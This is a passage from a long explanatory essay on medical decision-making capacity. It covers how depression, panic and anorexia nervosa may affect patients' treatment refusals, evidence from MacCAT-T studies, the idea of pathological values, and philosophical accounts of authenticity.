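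Most people predict their future feelings poorly, so a wrong prediction cannot be enough for incapacity. Halpern avoids this difficulty by looking at how the patient responds to evidence. Suppose Mr Adler, who would rather die of his bowel tumour than live with a stoma, believes he would never enjoy anything again with a bag. A nurse introduces him to a man who has had one for ten years and swims every week. Mr Adler might ask the man some questions and conclude that he would still hate it. He has kept his opinion, but he has taken in the evidence and can explain why it does not change his mind. If instead he could not say how the man's experience related to his own case, or what would count against his prediction, Halpern would have grounds for concern.

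The difference is one of degree, and ordinary people often hold beliefs that strongly resist evidence. A healthy man whose wife has just died may be certain that he will never be happy again, whatever the statistics about widowers show. Religious convictions can be just as resistant. Halpern's test would therefore take authority away from many people unless assessors applied it only to beliefs that were fixed by a crisis or illness and that the decision depends on. The widower's belief about his future happiness, for example, has no bearing on whether he should have a cataract removed.

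Waiting helps because the kind of belief Halpern describes lasts only as long as the emotion behind it. If Donna had to decide about an operation next month, her doctors could ask her again in two weeks, but a decision about antibiotics after surgery cannot wait that long.

Depression can limit the future a person is able to imagine, even without any single shock. The psychiatrist and philosopher Gerben Meynen, whose argument Hindmarch and colleagues summarise, describes a competent person as someone who sees the world as a network of possibilities, each leading to others. Mood affects which possibilities she sees, so a depressed person may weigh far fewer options. Owen, Freyenhagen, Hotopf and Martin (2015) interviewed depressed patients for *Temporal Inabilities and Decision-Making Capacity in Depression*. They argue that some decisions require a group of abilities for relating to one's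 own future, and that losing these abilities distinguishes severe depression from milder forms. A severely depressed woman might know the date of her next appointment but be unable to imagine that anything could be different for her next spring.

This gives an assessor something more specific to ask about than sadness. The assessor can ask what the patient expects to be doing in a year if treatment works, and whether the patient can describe any version of that year in which she feels better, as many sad people can.

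### Understanding a risk and not caring about it

Illness may change what a patient chooses even when she has no false beliefs about the future. Bursztajn and colleagues argue that mood disorders mainly change the meaning and weight a patient gives to risks and benefits. In their view, people value outcomes more by association and analogy than by logic, so a person who feels little but despair will undervalue the good outcomes and fixate on the bad ones. The professor had come to associate surgery with his wife's death, and note-taking would not have revealed that association.

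The bioethicist Carl Elliott made a sharper version of the claim in *Caring About Risks* (1997), which concerns severely depressed people who agree to take part in medical research. Such a person may understand that an experimental drug could damage the liver, and accept that this could happen to her, but not care. Her lack of concern would remain even if she appreciated the risk perfectly. Elliott thinks that people have capacity only if others can hold them accountable for their choices, and that this requires at least a minimal concern for their own welfare. He also requires the decision to reflect the person's true self, which is a question about authenticity.

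Healthy people also volunteer for dangerous research, sometimes out of kindness, and Elliott's requirement must avoid disqualifying them, which it probably can. An altruist choosing between two equally useful trials would pick the safer one, because she minds the risk and accepts it for the sake of something else. A person with no concern for herself would be indifferent between them, or might even prefer the more dangerous one.

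Most depressed people would pick the safer trial too, so a requirement this minimal would affect very few patients. A stricter one would face the objection from Hindmarch and colleagues that it is unclear how a lack of self-concern differs from low self-esteem, which is common and does not in itself deprive anyone of capacity. They also think that the ability to appreciate may already include minimal self-concern. It would on the wider meaning of appreciation that some critics use, but the MacCAT-T's appreciation items do not cover self-concern.

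In practice, changed beliefs and changed weights are hard to separate. Mark Sullivan and Stuart Youngner (1994), in *Depression, Competence, and the Right to Refuse Lifesaving Medical Treatment*, went through the symptoms of depression one by one. Helplessness makes a patient underestimate how well she could cope with a serious illness, which is a mistaken belief. Guilt may convince her that she deserves to suffer, which is closer to a judgement of value. Anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, may leave her unable to imagine anything that would make treatment worth enduring, and this affects both what she predicts and what she cares about.

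Doctors who overlook how depression can distort a decision may let a treatable patient die. Hindmarch and colleagues describe the case of John Smith, who had a worsening but treatable lung condition. His doctors knew he was severely depressed, but nobody tried to treat the depression. He refused treatment for his lungs and died.

The psychiatrist Abraham Rudnick proposed in 2002 that doctors compare a depressed patient's current preferences with those she had when well. If she has always refused a treatment, they should respect the refusal, but if the depression seems to have changed her preference, they should treat the depression before they accept the change. In a first episode, she has no earlier preferences about treating depression, so Rudnick would have doctors act in her best interests until she recovers. This seems to breach diagnostic neutrality, because it would take the decision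 away from everyone in a first depression, including those who are able to make it.

### What test scores show

The best-known figures on depression come from the MacArthur study, which Grisso and Appelbaum published in 1995. They tested 92 people hospitalized with major depression, using forerunners of the MacCAT-T that measured understanding, appreciation and reasoning. About three quarters of the patients performed adequately on all three abilities. The other 22 were impaired on at least one, and half of those 22 were impaired on appreciation.

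Hindmarch and colleagues searched for all the research on depression and capacity up to early 2012 and found only 17 publications, seven of them ethical analyses. Among the studies of patients, the proportion with impaired abilities or without capacity varied widely:

| Patients with depression | How researchers or doctors judged them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 92 inpatients (the MacArthur study) | Scores on three abilities | 24% impaired on at least one |
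| 35 inpatients | MacCAT-T scores, with several possible cut-offs | 3% to 20% impaired |
| The same 35 inpatients | Doctor's own judgement | 3% lacked capacity |
| 96 inpatients referred for electroconvulsive therapy | Doctor's own judgement | 22% lacked capacity |
| 67 people admitted to a psychiatric hospital | Clinician's judgement, guided by the MacCAT-T | 31% lacked capacity |

The spread comes partly from differences between patients and partly from the method of assessment. In the psychiatric hospital, people with more severely depressed mood were much more likely to lack capacity. A doctor relying on general experience found only one incapable patient in a group where seven were incapable by the stricter cut-offs.

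Seven of the 17 publications rely on cases and argument, and they mostly name appreciation as the ability that depression impairs. The scores support this only weakly. In one study, 40 severely depressed patients were considering electroconvulsive therapy, in which doctors pass a current through the brain to relieve depression. None scored below 2 out of 4 for appreciation. Doctors had found 22% of a similar group incapable, so Hindmarch and colleagues suspect a problem with the measurement. The comparison is only suggestive, because these were different patients in different hospitals and the doctors may have been too strict.

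The history of the appreciation items makes the suspicion more plausible. They grew out of American court cases about the right to refuse antipsychotic drugs, in which the patients often had delusions or denied being ill. Asking whether a patient accepts her diagnosis suits those cases, but many depressed people readily agree that they are depressed. In the psychiatric hospital, awareness of illness was a good guide to capacity in schizophrenia but a poor one in depression. Grisso and Appelbaum themselves acknowledged that they had found it difficult to write interview questions about appreciation for depressed patients.

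Distress outside psychiatric hospitals seems to affect scores even less. Sommerlatte and colleagues found no link between distress and scores in their German patients with advanced cancer. Of the 48 who completed a standard questionnaire, 52% had clinically relevant symptoms of anxiety and 58% of depression. But more distressed patients reported more conflict about their decision, on a scale that covers feeling uncertain, uninformed, unsupported and unclear about one's values. The correlations were fairly strong, at 0.56 for anxiety and 0.51 for depression, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

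The researchers conclude that MacCAT-T performance is independent of distress. That is too strong, because a study this small could easily have missed a moderate link. The most distressed patients may also have declined to take part. More importantly for this dispute, none of the participants had chosen purely palliative care, so the study included no one like Donna or the professor and cannot show how distress affects people who refuse treatment.

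Even a larger study that included refusers could not settle the main question of whether the four abilities are enough for capacity. Its scores would only measure how often depression damages those abilities, which seems to be fairly often when the depression is severe and much less often otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes this point about the existing studies, noting that researchers who conclude from them that depressed patients are capable are already relying on the four-abilities model.

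Following patients over time would provide better evidence. If depressed people who scored well reversed their refusals after recovery much more often than equally ill people who had never been depressed, depression had probably caused the refusals. Defenders could still reply that capable people's choices also depend on their moods. In one study, the odds of regaining capacity after a month of hospital treatment were about five times as high for patients with depression as for patients with schizophrenia and related disorders. Whichever side is right, this is a good reason to delay an irreversible decision when it can wait a month.

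### Fear of needles

Hermann and colleagues show that when someone needs an injection and wants the treatment but runs from the needle, her refusal has at least three possible explanations. Her fear may overwhelm her thinking, so that for those few minutes she cannot use what she knows. She may instead think clearly but have conflicting desires, wanting to get away from the needle but also to have the treatment and not let fear determine her choice. Or her thinking and desires may both be in order, but fear of a brief sting is too poor a reason to give up treatment she badly needs.

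Each explanation justifies a different response. If fear has overwhelmed her thinking, her doctors should try to calm her and ask again. If her desires conflict, they have some reason to act on the one she stands by when she reflects. If the problem is that her reason is a bad one, they might overrule her even when she is calm, but this would require them to apply a substantive standard.

The Court of Appeal in England considered such a refusal in *Re MB* (1997). A 23-year-old woman was close to giving birth, and her doctors advised a caesarean section because the baby was breech. She agreed to the operation but panicked at the needle and refused the anaesthetic. The judges held that her panic had made her temporarily unable to decide, so the doctors could lawfully go ahead in her best interests.

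The judges explained that she lacked capacity because her thinking was overwhelmed. They accepted that fear of an operation may be a rational reason for refusing one, but said that fear may also "paralyse the will". A bad reason was not enough to show incapacity, since they also said that a woman with capacity may refuse treatment for an irrational reason or for none at all, even if she or her baby may die as a result. Her conflicting desires still seem to have counted against her refusal, because she had consistently wanted the caesarean and this made it easier to see her panic as interfering with her decision. If she had calmly said for months that she would never accept a needle, the judges would have had much less reason to call her incapable.

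The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a woman closer to that second case. She refuses electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression because she is deeply afraid of it, although she once agreed to it and it helped her. No other treatment has worked. Her refusal fits what she currently cares about most, so she would pass a procedural test. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert would still find her incapable, because they think most reasonable people would consider the choice irrational. An assessor could use the same standard to find a patient incapable when she stops dialysis because she has had enough of it, since reasonable people disagree about how much suffering is too much.

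Halpern would want to know how the woman interprets her own experience. If she remembers that the therapy helped, but says the fear beforehand was so terrible that she will not go through it again, she has taken the evidence into account. If she is certain that the therapy will kill her this time, and her safe recovery last time makes no difference to her, fear has fixed her belief that she will die.

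### Who decides that an emotion distorts

Assessors tend to call an emotion distorting when they dislike the choice it leads to, and this remains the main objection to adding emotion to the test. If Donna had been in the same shock but had agreed to every drug her doctors offered, nobody would have called a psychiatrist. More than half of the German cancer patients who returned the questionnaire had clinically relevant anxiety or depression, but they were accepting treatment and their doctors went ahead with it.

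Assessors can overlook a distortion when they sympathise with a decision, as well as imagine one when they disapprove. Paul Appelbaum and Loren Roth wrote in 1982 that depression is especially hard to recognise when a patient refuses treatment, because it looks like "Just the way I would think if it happened to me". A young doctor who believes that life with no legs and no husband would be unbearable may find Donna's refusal sensible and ask no more questions.

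Halpern replies that assessors should test how a patient's beliefs respond to evidence and leave the patient's values alone. Hermann and colleagues report that Halpern refuses to call a depressed person incompetent merely for placing a low value on life. If he keeps his cognitive abilities and responds to evidence, others should respect his choice. The assessor then does not need an opinion about whether he ought to want to live. Ms G would fail Halpern's test, but Elliott's research volunteer, who has every fact right and does not care what happens to her, would pass it.

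That is a real drawback, though probably one worth accepting. Elliott's volunteer is troubling, but an assessor who judges how much a patient ought to care about herself has little to go on except the assessor's own values. Two people can examine evidence about the future together even when they want different things. A fair assessor would have to apply the test to consent as well as refusal. If a man agrees to a fifth round of chemotherapy because he is certain of a cure, and no scan can change his mind, his thinking has the same fault as Donna's.

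A harder problem arises when a patient turns a prediction into a preference. While Donna says that she will never be happy again, the assessor can discuss the evidence with her. She may then say that she might well be happy in two years, but that she does not want to live through them. No evidence contradicts that, and under Halpern's test she can now refuse the antibiotics. The conversation may have uncovered what she really thinks, or she may still be choosing out of grief and merely giving a reason that nobody can dispute. In that case Hawkins, whose own test asks whether the choice is a serious mistake by Donna's own lights, would still want to stop her.

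## Values that come from an illness: the case of anorexia nervosa

People with anorexia nervosa sometimes tell their doctors that they would rather die than gain weight. This is a preference, so no evidence about their future can prove it wrong. Anorexia is a mental disorder in which people starve themselves, usually because they are intensely afraid of gaining weight. It mostly begins in adolescence, and people who have it die at more than five times the expected rate. Treatment requires them to gain weight, so many refuse it, and some, like Hawkins's Terence, do so while accepting everything their doctors tell them. Some critics of the four-abilities model think that such a refusal may not show capacity, because it is based on what they call a *pathological value*, one that comes from the illness.

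### The Oxford interviews

The term comes from a group of researchers at the University of Oxford. For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa*, Tan, Hope and colleagues (2006) interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents. The interviews were long and loosely structured so that the researchers could find any feature of the patients' thinking that might be relevant to their competence, even if no existing test covered it. The patients also took the MacCAT-T and filled in five short questionnaires about their symptoms.

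The patients with anorexia had MacCAT-T scores close to those of healthy people. In the interviews, however, they described difficulties with thinking and a change in what they cared about. One called thinness "the most important thing in my life" and said that relationships mattered much less. Others put thinness above family, work or staying alive. In *Appreciating Anorexia*, Grisso and Appelbaum (2006) summarise the most troubling answers, which came from patients who knew they might die and would rather die than lose their identity or feel disgusting.

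A few answers showed a different problem. An article from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, quotes one of the Oxford group's patients, who had heard the doctors' warning but did not think it applied to her, because "you have to be really thin to die, and I'm fat". Hawkins counts two of the ten patients as clearly lacking appreciation, although all ten passed the MacCAT-T. A patient could do well on the appreciation items by accepting that she is ill and that treatment might help, yet still think herself too fat to die. Better interview questions would fix this problem, but the other eight cases challenge the standards themselves.

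Ten patients are enough to show that someone can pass the MacCAT-T interview and still rank thinness above her life, but not how often this happens. The researchers did not conduct the same long interviews with healthy girls, some of whom might also have made dramatic statements about their weight. Van Elburg, Danner and colleagues (2021), in *Mental Capacity, Decision-Making and Emotion Dysregulation in Severe Enduring Anorexia Nervosa*, also describe the capacity testing as retrospective, which makes it weaker evidence of how the patients thought while they were refusing treatment. In a commentary on the study, *But I Don't Feel It*, Jochen Vollmann (2006) noted that the severity of patients' symptoms, their MacCAT-T scores and the difficulties they voiced in interviews were unrelated. This would be expected if the MacCAT-T missed those difficulties, but ten patients are too few to establish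 it.

### Larger numbers

Elzakkers, Danner and colleagues (2016) carried out the main later study, *Mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa*, at a national treatment centre in the Netherlands. The 70 women in the study had severe anorexia, were 27 years old on average and had been ill for more than eight years. Their average body mass index was 15.5, or about 42 kilograms for a woman 1.65 metres tall, and the normal range starts at 18.5. Experienced psychiatrists judged that 46 of the women had full capacity to consent to treatment and that 24, about a third, had diminished capacity.

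| | Full capacity | Diminished capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Average body mass index | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Average appreciation score, out of 4 | 3.82 | 3.48 |
| Average severity of eating-disorder symptoms, out of 6 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Earlier treatment for an eating disorder | 65% | 91% |
| Estimated share with no remission after two years | 27% | 54% |

The psychiatrists found full capacity in 43% of the women whose body mass index was below 15, so low weight alone did not determine their verdicts. The women with diminished capacity scored no higher than the others on the symptom measure, which includes questions about how much weight and shape matter to the patient. This casts some doubt on the view that pathological values explain the psychiatrists' verdicts. However, the measure has no question about whether thinness matters more than life, so the two groups could still have differed on that.

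Elzakkers and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of mental capacity to consent to treatment in anorexia nervosa*, also counted how many of the women had diminished capacity according to the MacCAT-T. The total was almost the same, at 25, but patient-by-patient agreement between the two methods was poor. It was 0.23 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. With totals of this size, only about 12 women can have had diminished capacity by both methods.

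The comparison shows that at least one of the methods makes many mistakes with these patients, but it doesn't show which one. Critics of the MacCAT-T can say that the psychiatrists noticed something in the other dozen women that the interview missed. But the interview also flagged about a dozen women whom the psychiatrists thought capable, and psychiatrists who judge capacity without a structured interview often disagree with one another.

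Van Elburg and colleagues, several of whom worked on the Dutch study, conclude from it that poor appreciation is the main cause of diminished capacity in anorexia. But the appreciation scores of women with and without diminished capacity differed little at the start. Those with diminished capacity averaged 3.48, about the same as the German cancer patients in Sommerlatte's study. Two years later, the average for women with diminished capacity had fallen to 2.9 while the other group's stayed at 3.8, but by then only 50 of the 70 participants remained.

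Turrell, Peterson-Badali and Katzman (2011) tested adolescents with anorexia and found mild problems with reasoning. According to the iaedp Foundation's *Can Teenagers with AN Give Consent for Treatment?*, a summary for eating-disorder professionals, the participants chose treatments for invented patients with depression or scoliosis, a curvature of the spine. An adolescent who is starving herself might still choose sensibly for a patient with scoliosis, so the study has little bearing on pathological values.

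### The argument from pathological values

Three premises support the conclusion that these refusals do not show capacity:

- The patient ranks thinness above her life because of her anorexia.
- This ranking drives her refusal.
- A refusal driven by a value that comes from a mental disorder does not show capacity.

In *Anorexia and the MacCAT-T Test for Mental Competence*, Charland agreed with the Oxford group that a theory of capacity needs some notion of pathological value.

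### Whether the value comes from the illness

"Anorexia" is the name for a group of symptoms, and doctors diagnose it partly by one of them, an intense fear of fatness. Saying that anorexia causes a patient's fear of fatness may therefore explain as little as saying that a man cannot sleep because he has insomnia.

Supporters can make the claim informative by naming a cause other than the value itself. Starvation is one candidate, since it affects the brain and makes people more rigid and compulsive. If a patient cares less about thinness after a few months of eating properly, without anyone having argued with her about it, starvation probably helped to sustain the value. The disorder also seems able to occur without the value, since the psychiatrist Sing Lee described patients in Hong Kong who starved themselves but had no fear of fatness. This suggests that "anorexia" is not merely another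 word for valuing thinness too highly.

Hermann and colleagues report a further argument, that the excessive value placed on thinness is likely to disappear when the disorder subsides, which suggests that this value belongs to the disorder. For example, a girl might care mainly about her friends and her piano lessons until she is 14, care only about her weight for three years, and then go back to her friends and the piano.

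This evidence is partly circular, because researchers often count the change in values as part of recovery. In the follow-up of the Dutch patients, full remission required a normal weight, the return of menstruation and an end to disabling anorexic thoughts. A woman who reached a normal weight but still thought about little except thinness would not have counted as in full remission. Researchers could avoid this circularity by asking everyone whose weight had returned to normal, whatever their diagnosis, how they now ranked thinness among their values.

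Patients' later views of forced treatment are also relevant. Tan, Stewart and colleagues interviewed 29 young women for *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (2010), and note earlier research suggesting that patients can later change their minds about compulsion. A woman who is glad that doctors overruled her no longer endorses her refusal, but this does not show which of her values were really hers at the time, since forced treatment may itself have changed them. Such interviews also leave out anyone who died, and probably many who remain angry and want nothing more to do with doctors.

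It is reasonable to say that the girl who returned to the piano had valued thinness because of her illness. This is less clear for a dancer who had wanted above all to be thin for years before she became ill.

### Whether the value drives the refusal

A patient with anorexia can refuse treatment for ordinary reasons. Suppose a woman of 40 has been in hospital eight times, gained weight each time and lost it within months. She refuses a ninth admission because she expects the same result and hates the ward. She may still value thinness too highly, but many people without that value would also refuse.

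An assessor could ask a woman with anorexia who refuses treatment whether she would accept one that repaired her heart and bones without making her heavier. If she would, she is probably refusing treatment because she would gain weight. If she would still refuse because she has had enough of hospitals, her fear of fatness may have little to do with her decision. Her answer wouldn't settle the matter, since people are not always good at predicting what they would do.

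The value also does not always lead patients to refuse treatment. Nearly all the women in the Dutch study (92%) followed the treatment advice, although they were severely ill and many were badly distressed about their weight. Other factors must therefore help to explain why some patients refuse, perhaps stronger fear, worse experiences of treatment or less support at home. Assessors who attribute every refusal to the illness will not discover these factors.

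### Whether the origin of a value matters

In *Does Decision-Making Capacity Require the Absence of Pathological Values?*, the philosopher Demian Whiting (2009) rejected the remaining premise. Capacity is an ability, and Whiting denied that a value impairs a person's ability to decide merely because it comes from a disorder. Suppose that a jockey's ambition and a woman's anorexia lead each of them to think that staying thin is worth risking death. If they understand the danger and reason about it equally well, it is hard to name an ability that he has and she lacks.

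Illness also gives people values that nobody wants to disqualify. After a heart attack, a man may care more about his children and less about his job. If he then turns down an operation so that he can attend his daughter's wedding, his doctors would not call him incapable just because a disease had changed his priorities.

Tan, Stewart and Hope replied in the same year, in *Decision-making as a broader concept*. If capacity is simply a set of skills, Whiting is right, because a skill is the same whatever goals it serves. But doctors assess capacity to find out whether they must honour a patient's decision, and they might have reason not to honour it even though her skills are intact, for example if they doubt that the decision is really hers.

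The Oxford group would then have to explain why a disorder is a worse source of values than other influences. Nobody chooses her upbringing, and girls also learn to want to be thin from advertising and friends. One answer is that the values that come from anorexia conflict with almost everything else the patient cares about, including her family, her education and her health. That conflict among her values is a good reason for concern, but it would be just as serious if a friend had caused it.

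Whiting's objection is also compatible with a pathological value damaging one of the four abilities. A patient who can think only about her next meal may be unable to compare two treatments. The assessor should then find her incapable because she cannot make the comparison, and would not need to know where her preoccupation came from.

### Capacity and the diagnosis

In principle, someone who accepts the argument from pathological values can remain neutral about thinness. The jockey would keep his right to choose, because his value did not come from a disorder. *The ability to value*, a recent proposal to extend the four-abilities model, nevertheless objects that judging a patient by the content of her values breaks value neutrality. Supporters of the argument can answer that they are judging where the value came from. But a patient may also have become religious, or more ambitious at school,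 since she fell ill, and nobody calls those values pathological. Assessors who single out thinness because it is harmful are judging its content, while those who single it out because it appears in the diagnostic criteria are relying on the diagnosis to decide which values are pathological.

The problem has come up at the Court of Protection, which decides cases about people in England and Wales who may lack capacity. The Open Justice Court of Protection's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024) quotes a member of the public who had observed the hearing of a woman called Pam. Pam spoke eloquently, and the psychiatrists struggled to explain why she lacked capacity. The observer wondered whether people were assuming that no patient with anorexia could ever have it. The article answers that anorexia deeply affects thinking about food and weight but leaves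 thinking about other matters, such as money, relatively intact.

This answer is consistent with the principle that capacity is specific to each decision, but it does not remove the observer's worry. If anorexia always disables thinking about food, then the diagnosis alone establishes that a patient lacks capacity to make decisions about food. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* (2023) reports the complaint that such assessments are circular, because assessors presume incapacity from the anorexia and do not engage with the patient's reasoning.

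Psychiatrists tend to make this presumption when surveyed about patients in general. *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa* (2008), a questionnaire study by members of the Oxford group, found that 72% of psychiatrists agreed that anorexia influences treatment refusals, which therefore do not fully reflect the patient's true wishes. While 40% believed that patients with mild anorexia could reason properly about treatment, only 8% believed this of patients with severe anorexia. Yet the Dutch psychiatrists, who assessed severely ill women one at a time, found two thirds of them capable. The two groups worked in different countries and the Dutch patients were adults, but the difference is large enough to suggest that opinions about the diagnosis are a poor guide to an individual patient's capacity.

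For *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, Takimoto (2022) gave eating disorder physicians a description of a patient refusing treatment. Only 23% in Japan, 32% in the United Kingdom and 35% in the United States thought that patients with anorexia lacked capacity. These physicians gave more weight to pathological values than their colleagues did. Many specialists therefore already use something like the Oxford group's idea, although the MacCAT-T has no item for it and specialists disagree about the result.

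Many people may think that a patient's capacity does not settle whether doctors should respect her refusal. In *Indications for involuntary hospitalization for refusal of treatment in severe anorexia nervosa* (2022), 73 members of Japanese boards that review psychiatric admissions considered a similar case. Twenty-five thought the patient lacked capacity, and 22 of them attributed this to her wish to be thin or her fear of obesity. The other 48 thought she fully or mostly had capacity, but 40 of them said doctors should still not respect her refusal.

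The law in England and Wales sometimes permits this too. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors can detain some people with mental disorders and treat the disorder against their will even if they have capacity, and feeding can count as treatment for anorexia. Defenders of the four-abilities model could therefore say that doctors can save Terence without changing the test. But a capable refusal then counts for less when the person has a mental illness, which is the kind of inequality that diagnostic neutrality was meant to prevent.

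### The reply from appreciation

Grisso and Appelbaum thought that the existing test could deal with these patients. In their 2006 reply, they argued that most patients who lack appreciation apply their values in a way that distorts reality. Many patients with anorexia, for instance, believe that they are fat when they are dangerously thin. If a patient refuses treatment because of such a belief, an assessor can conclude that the patient lacks appreciation without needing a new category of pathological values.

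Clinicians report many patients like this. *First, do no harm* (2022), an article opposing the diagnosis of "terminal" anorexia, describes patients who are good at listing the risks and benefits of treatment but fail to see how the information applies to them. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* adds that people with anorexia often clearly do not want to die, but may not see their own death as imminent. These patients are mistaken about a fact, and in an emergency the mistake could be fatal. Tan and colleagues had also met some patients like this.

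Hermann and colleagues object that Grisso and Appelbaum confuse values with beliefs. A patient may wrongly believe that she is fat, or she may value thinness only because she is ill. These are separate reasons for doubting her capacity, and the second can apply without the first. Terence knows how thin he is and what will happen to him, so an assessor would find no factual errors to correct.

Some statements are hard to classify as beliefs or values. When a patient says that she would be disgusting at a normal weight, she may mean that other people would recoil from her, which is false. She may mean that she would feel disgusted with herself, which may well be true. Or she may mean that a body of normal size is disgusting in itself, which is a value judgement that facts about her weight or appearance cannot refute. Grisso and Appelbaum's reply works for the false belief about other people,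 and could work for the prediction about her own feelings if she were wrongly certain that they would never change, but it does not work for the value judgement. The assessor cannot know which of these she means without asking questions beyond those in the MacCAT-T.

Patients can fail to acknowledge an illness for different reasons. *Revisiting poor insight into illness in anorexia nervosa* describes a study that aimed to separate patients who did not realise that anyone saw a problem from those who realised it and disagreed. The 39 patients answered the same questions twice, once with their own opinion and once with the opinion they thought their clinicians held. A patient who knows what her doctors think may have weighed their view and rejected it, or she may be unable to take it seriously. In either case she would get the same low mark on the MacCAT-T unless the examiner asked why she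 disagreed.

If the reply widens appreciation to include values, the assessor is judging Terence's values after all, under the name of an ability that was supposed to concern facts. Van Elburg and colleagues at one point describe appreciation as the value that patients assign to their illness or to the proposed treatment. On this definition, Terence would lack appreciation because he gives so little value to a treatment that would save him.

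### Feeling fat as an illusion

Some of the Oxford researchers later gave a different explanation of what goes wrong. *Agency, ambivalence and authenticity* (Hope, Tan and colleagues, 2013) drew on detailed interviews with females aged 15 to 26 who had anorexia. It argued that feelings, particularly anxiety, can dominate a patient's beliefs, so that the real grounds for her decision differ from the reasons she gives.

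They compared the feeling of fatness to an optical illusion. In a well-known example, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards at its ends and the other has them pointing inwards. The lines still look unequal after someone has measured them. In the same way, a patient can read her weight on the scale, accept that it is dangerously low, and still feel fat.

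Someone looking at the lines can easily ignore the illusion because it has no consequences for them. The patient's feeling comes with anxiety and self-disgust, and it returns whenever she has to eat. Hermann and colleagues describe such patients as understanding the objective evidence but judging their weight by a purely subjective standard. A patient like this could do well on the appreciation items, because she can sincerely tell the examiner that she is underweight, and then act on the feeling at a meal an hour later.

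On this account, a patient who says she would rather die than gain weight may also have formed that preference only during the consultation. Psychologists have found that people often have no settled preference until someone asks for one, and then make one up on the spot from whatever is on their minds. A doctor might tell a frightened patient who has just refused to eat that she will die if she goes on, and ask whether that is really what she wants. She may never have compared death with weight gain before. She only knows that she cannot bear to gain weight, so she says that she would rather die, which makes sense of her refusal.

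If this is right, the argument from pathological values is wrong about such a patient. Her refusal comes from fear, as the refusal of the needle did in *Re MB*, although her fear returns at every meal. It does not come from ranking thinness above life, because she had no such ranking until the doctor asked. The assessor therefore has to find out whether fear prevents her from using what she knows, and does not have to say that her values are bad or belong to an illness.

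An assessor can test this, because a constructed preference should change with the setting. He could ask about death and weight on several days, away from mealtimes and when nobody is threatening to feed her, and also ask about her plans for next year. If she talks about going to university and is shocked at the idea of dying before then, her earlier statement was probably not a considered choice. Hope and colleagues found that conflict between patients' feelings and the evidence made their preferences and beliefs unstable. But their findings came from interviews, not an experiment, so they could not show that a doctor's question created the preference.

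Healthy people also construct preferences when someone asks them a hard question, so treating construction alone as proof of incapacity would violate inclusivity. Mr Adler may never have compared a stoma with death until his surgeon raised it. His capacity would depend on whether he could keep to his answer after thinking it over and connect it with the rest of what he cared about, which some patients with anorexia could not do. Repeated interviews also take time, which a patient close to starvation may not have.

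The illusion account works least well for a patient whose preference never changes. Charland, Hope, Stewart and Tan proposed an explanation for such constancy in *Anorexia Nervosa as a Passion* (2013). They borrowed the word "passion" from the French psychologist Théodule Ribot, who used it for a lasting emotional state that organises a person's thoughts and feelings around one fixed idea. Unlike an ordinary fear, which passes, a passion for thinness may last for years and gradually shape what the patient notices, whom she sees and how she plans her days. She does not have to invent a reason when the doctor asks, because she already has one that she has long lived by.

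This makes the refusal easier to understand but also harder to dismiss. Artists, saints and mountaineers have also organised their lives around one idea and risked death for it. A woman who has calmly said the same thing for ten years, on good days and bad, shows none of the instability that would give an assessor grounds to doubt her. She may also regard the anorexia as part of who she is, in which case her doctors cannot simply tell her that the value belongs to the illness and not to her.

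## Authenticity and the ability to value

If doctors tell a patient that a value belongs to her illness rather than to her, they need some account of what makes a value a person's own. Philosophers call this property authenticity. They have explained it in several ways, which often lead to opposite conclusions about the same patient.

### Four accounts of what makes a value one's own

On the simplest account, a value is a person's own if it is stable. Buchanan and Brock require only enough stability for a patient to state a decision and stick to it until her doctors have carried it out. Hermann and colleagues describe a man with cancer who would not meet even this standard, because he keeps switching between wanting more treatment and wanting a peaceful death. A stricter version would require the value to have lasted for years.

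Other writers compare the value with the person's past character. Severe depression can change a patient's wishes so much that her choices no longer resemble those she made when she was well. This is why Elliott doubted that the choices of severely depressed research volunteers were truly their own.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt looked instead at what people think of their own desires. He distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. On a common reading of Frankfurt, if a smoker wants to be rid of her desire for a cigarette, that desire is not authentic, because she does not endorse it. Gough (2025), in *Affect, Autonomy, Authenticity, and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, describes later versions of this idea. For Jonathan Pugh, a desire is authentic only if the person prefers to be moved by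 it and this preference fits her other preferences and her beliefs. John Christman asks whether she could still accept the desire as part of her life story after thinking hard about how she came to have it.

A value may also count as a person's own because it expresses her true self, or who she is "deep down". People use this idea when they forgive an ill or angry friend's cruel remark because he was "not himself".

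### One addiction, four answers

In *Cynthia's Dilemma* (2002), Charland asked whether people addicted to heroin are competent to consent to a clinical trial in which doctors prescribe it to them. He thought addiction, like anorexia, could give people values that come from the disorder. An addicted person is also almost certain to accept the drug if offered it, which on Charland's view may make her consent meaningless.

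Suppose Ruth, who is 38, has used heroin for 14 years. Before that she was a cautious nurse who hardly drank. She craves heroin every morning and wishes she did not. The table compares this case with two variations, one in which she is content to be a user and one in which she wakes up in hospital after an overdose and decides to quit.

| What makes a desire her own | Craving she wishes she did not have | Craving she is content with | Decision to quit after the overdose |
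|---|---|---|---|
| Stability over years | Hers | Hers | Not yet hers |
| Fit with her character before heroin | Not hers | Not hers | Hers |
| Endorsement on reflection | Not hers | Hers | Hers |
| Expression of her true self | Probably not hers | Depends on who is judging | Probably hers |

The test of stability over years gives the oddest results. Under it, Ruth's craving counts as her own because she has had it for so long, and her wish to quit is doubtful because it is one day old. The test of past character gives more plausible answers, but only if the assessor compares her with herself as a nurse at 24 rather than with herself at 37. The test of endorsement distinguishes a reluctant user from a contented one, although heroin itself may have caused the contentment.

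Ruth's craving may not be her reason for joining the trial, so none of these answers settles whether she can consent to it. She might join because heroin from a clinic is safer than heroin from a dealer and she wants to stay alive for her daughter. She would endorse that reason however long she reflected on it. An assessor who rejected her consent because her craving was inauthentic would keep her out of a treatment that fits her other values.

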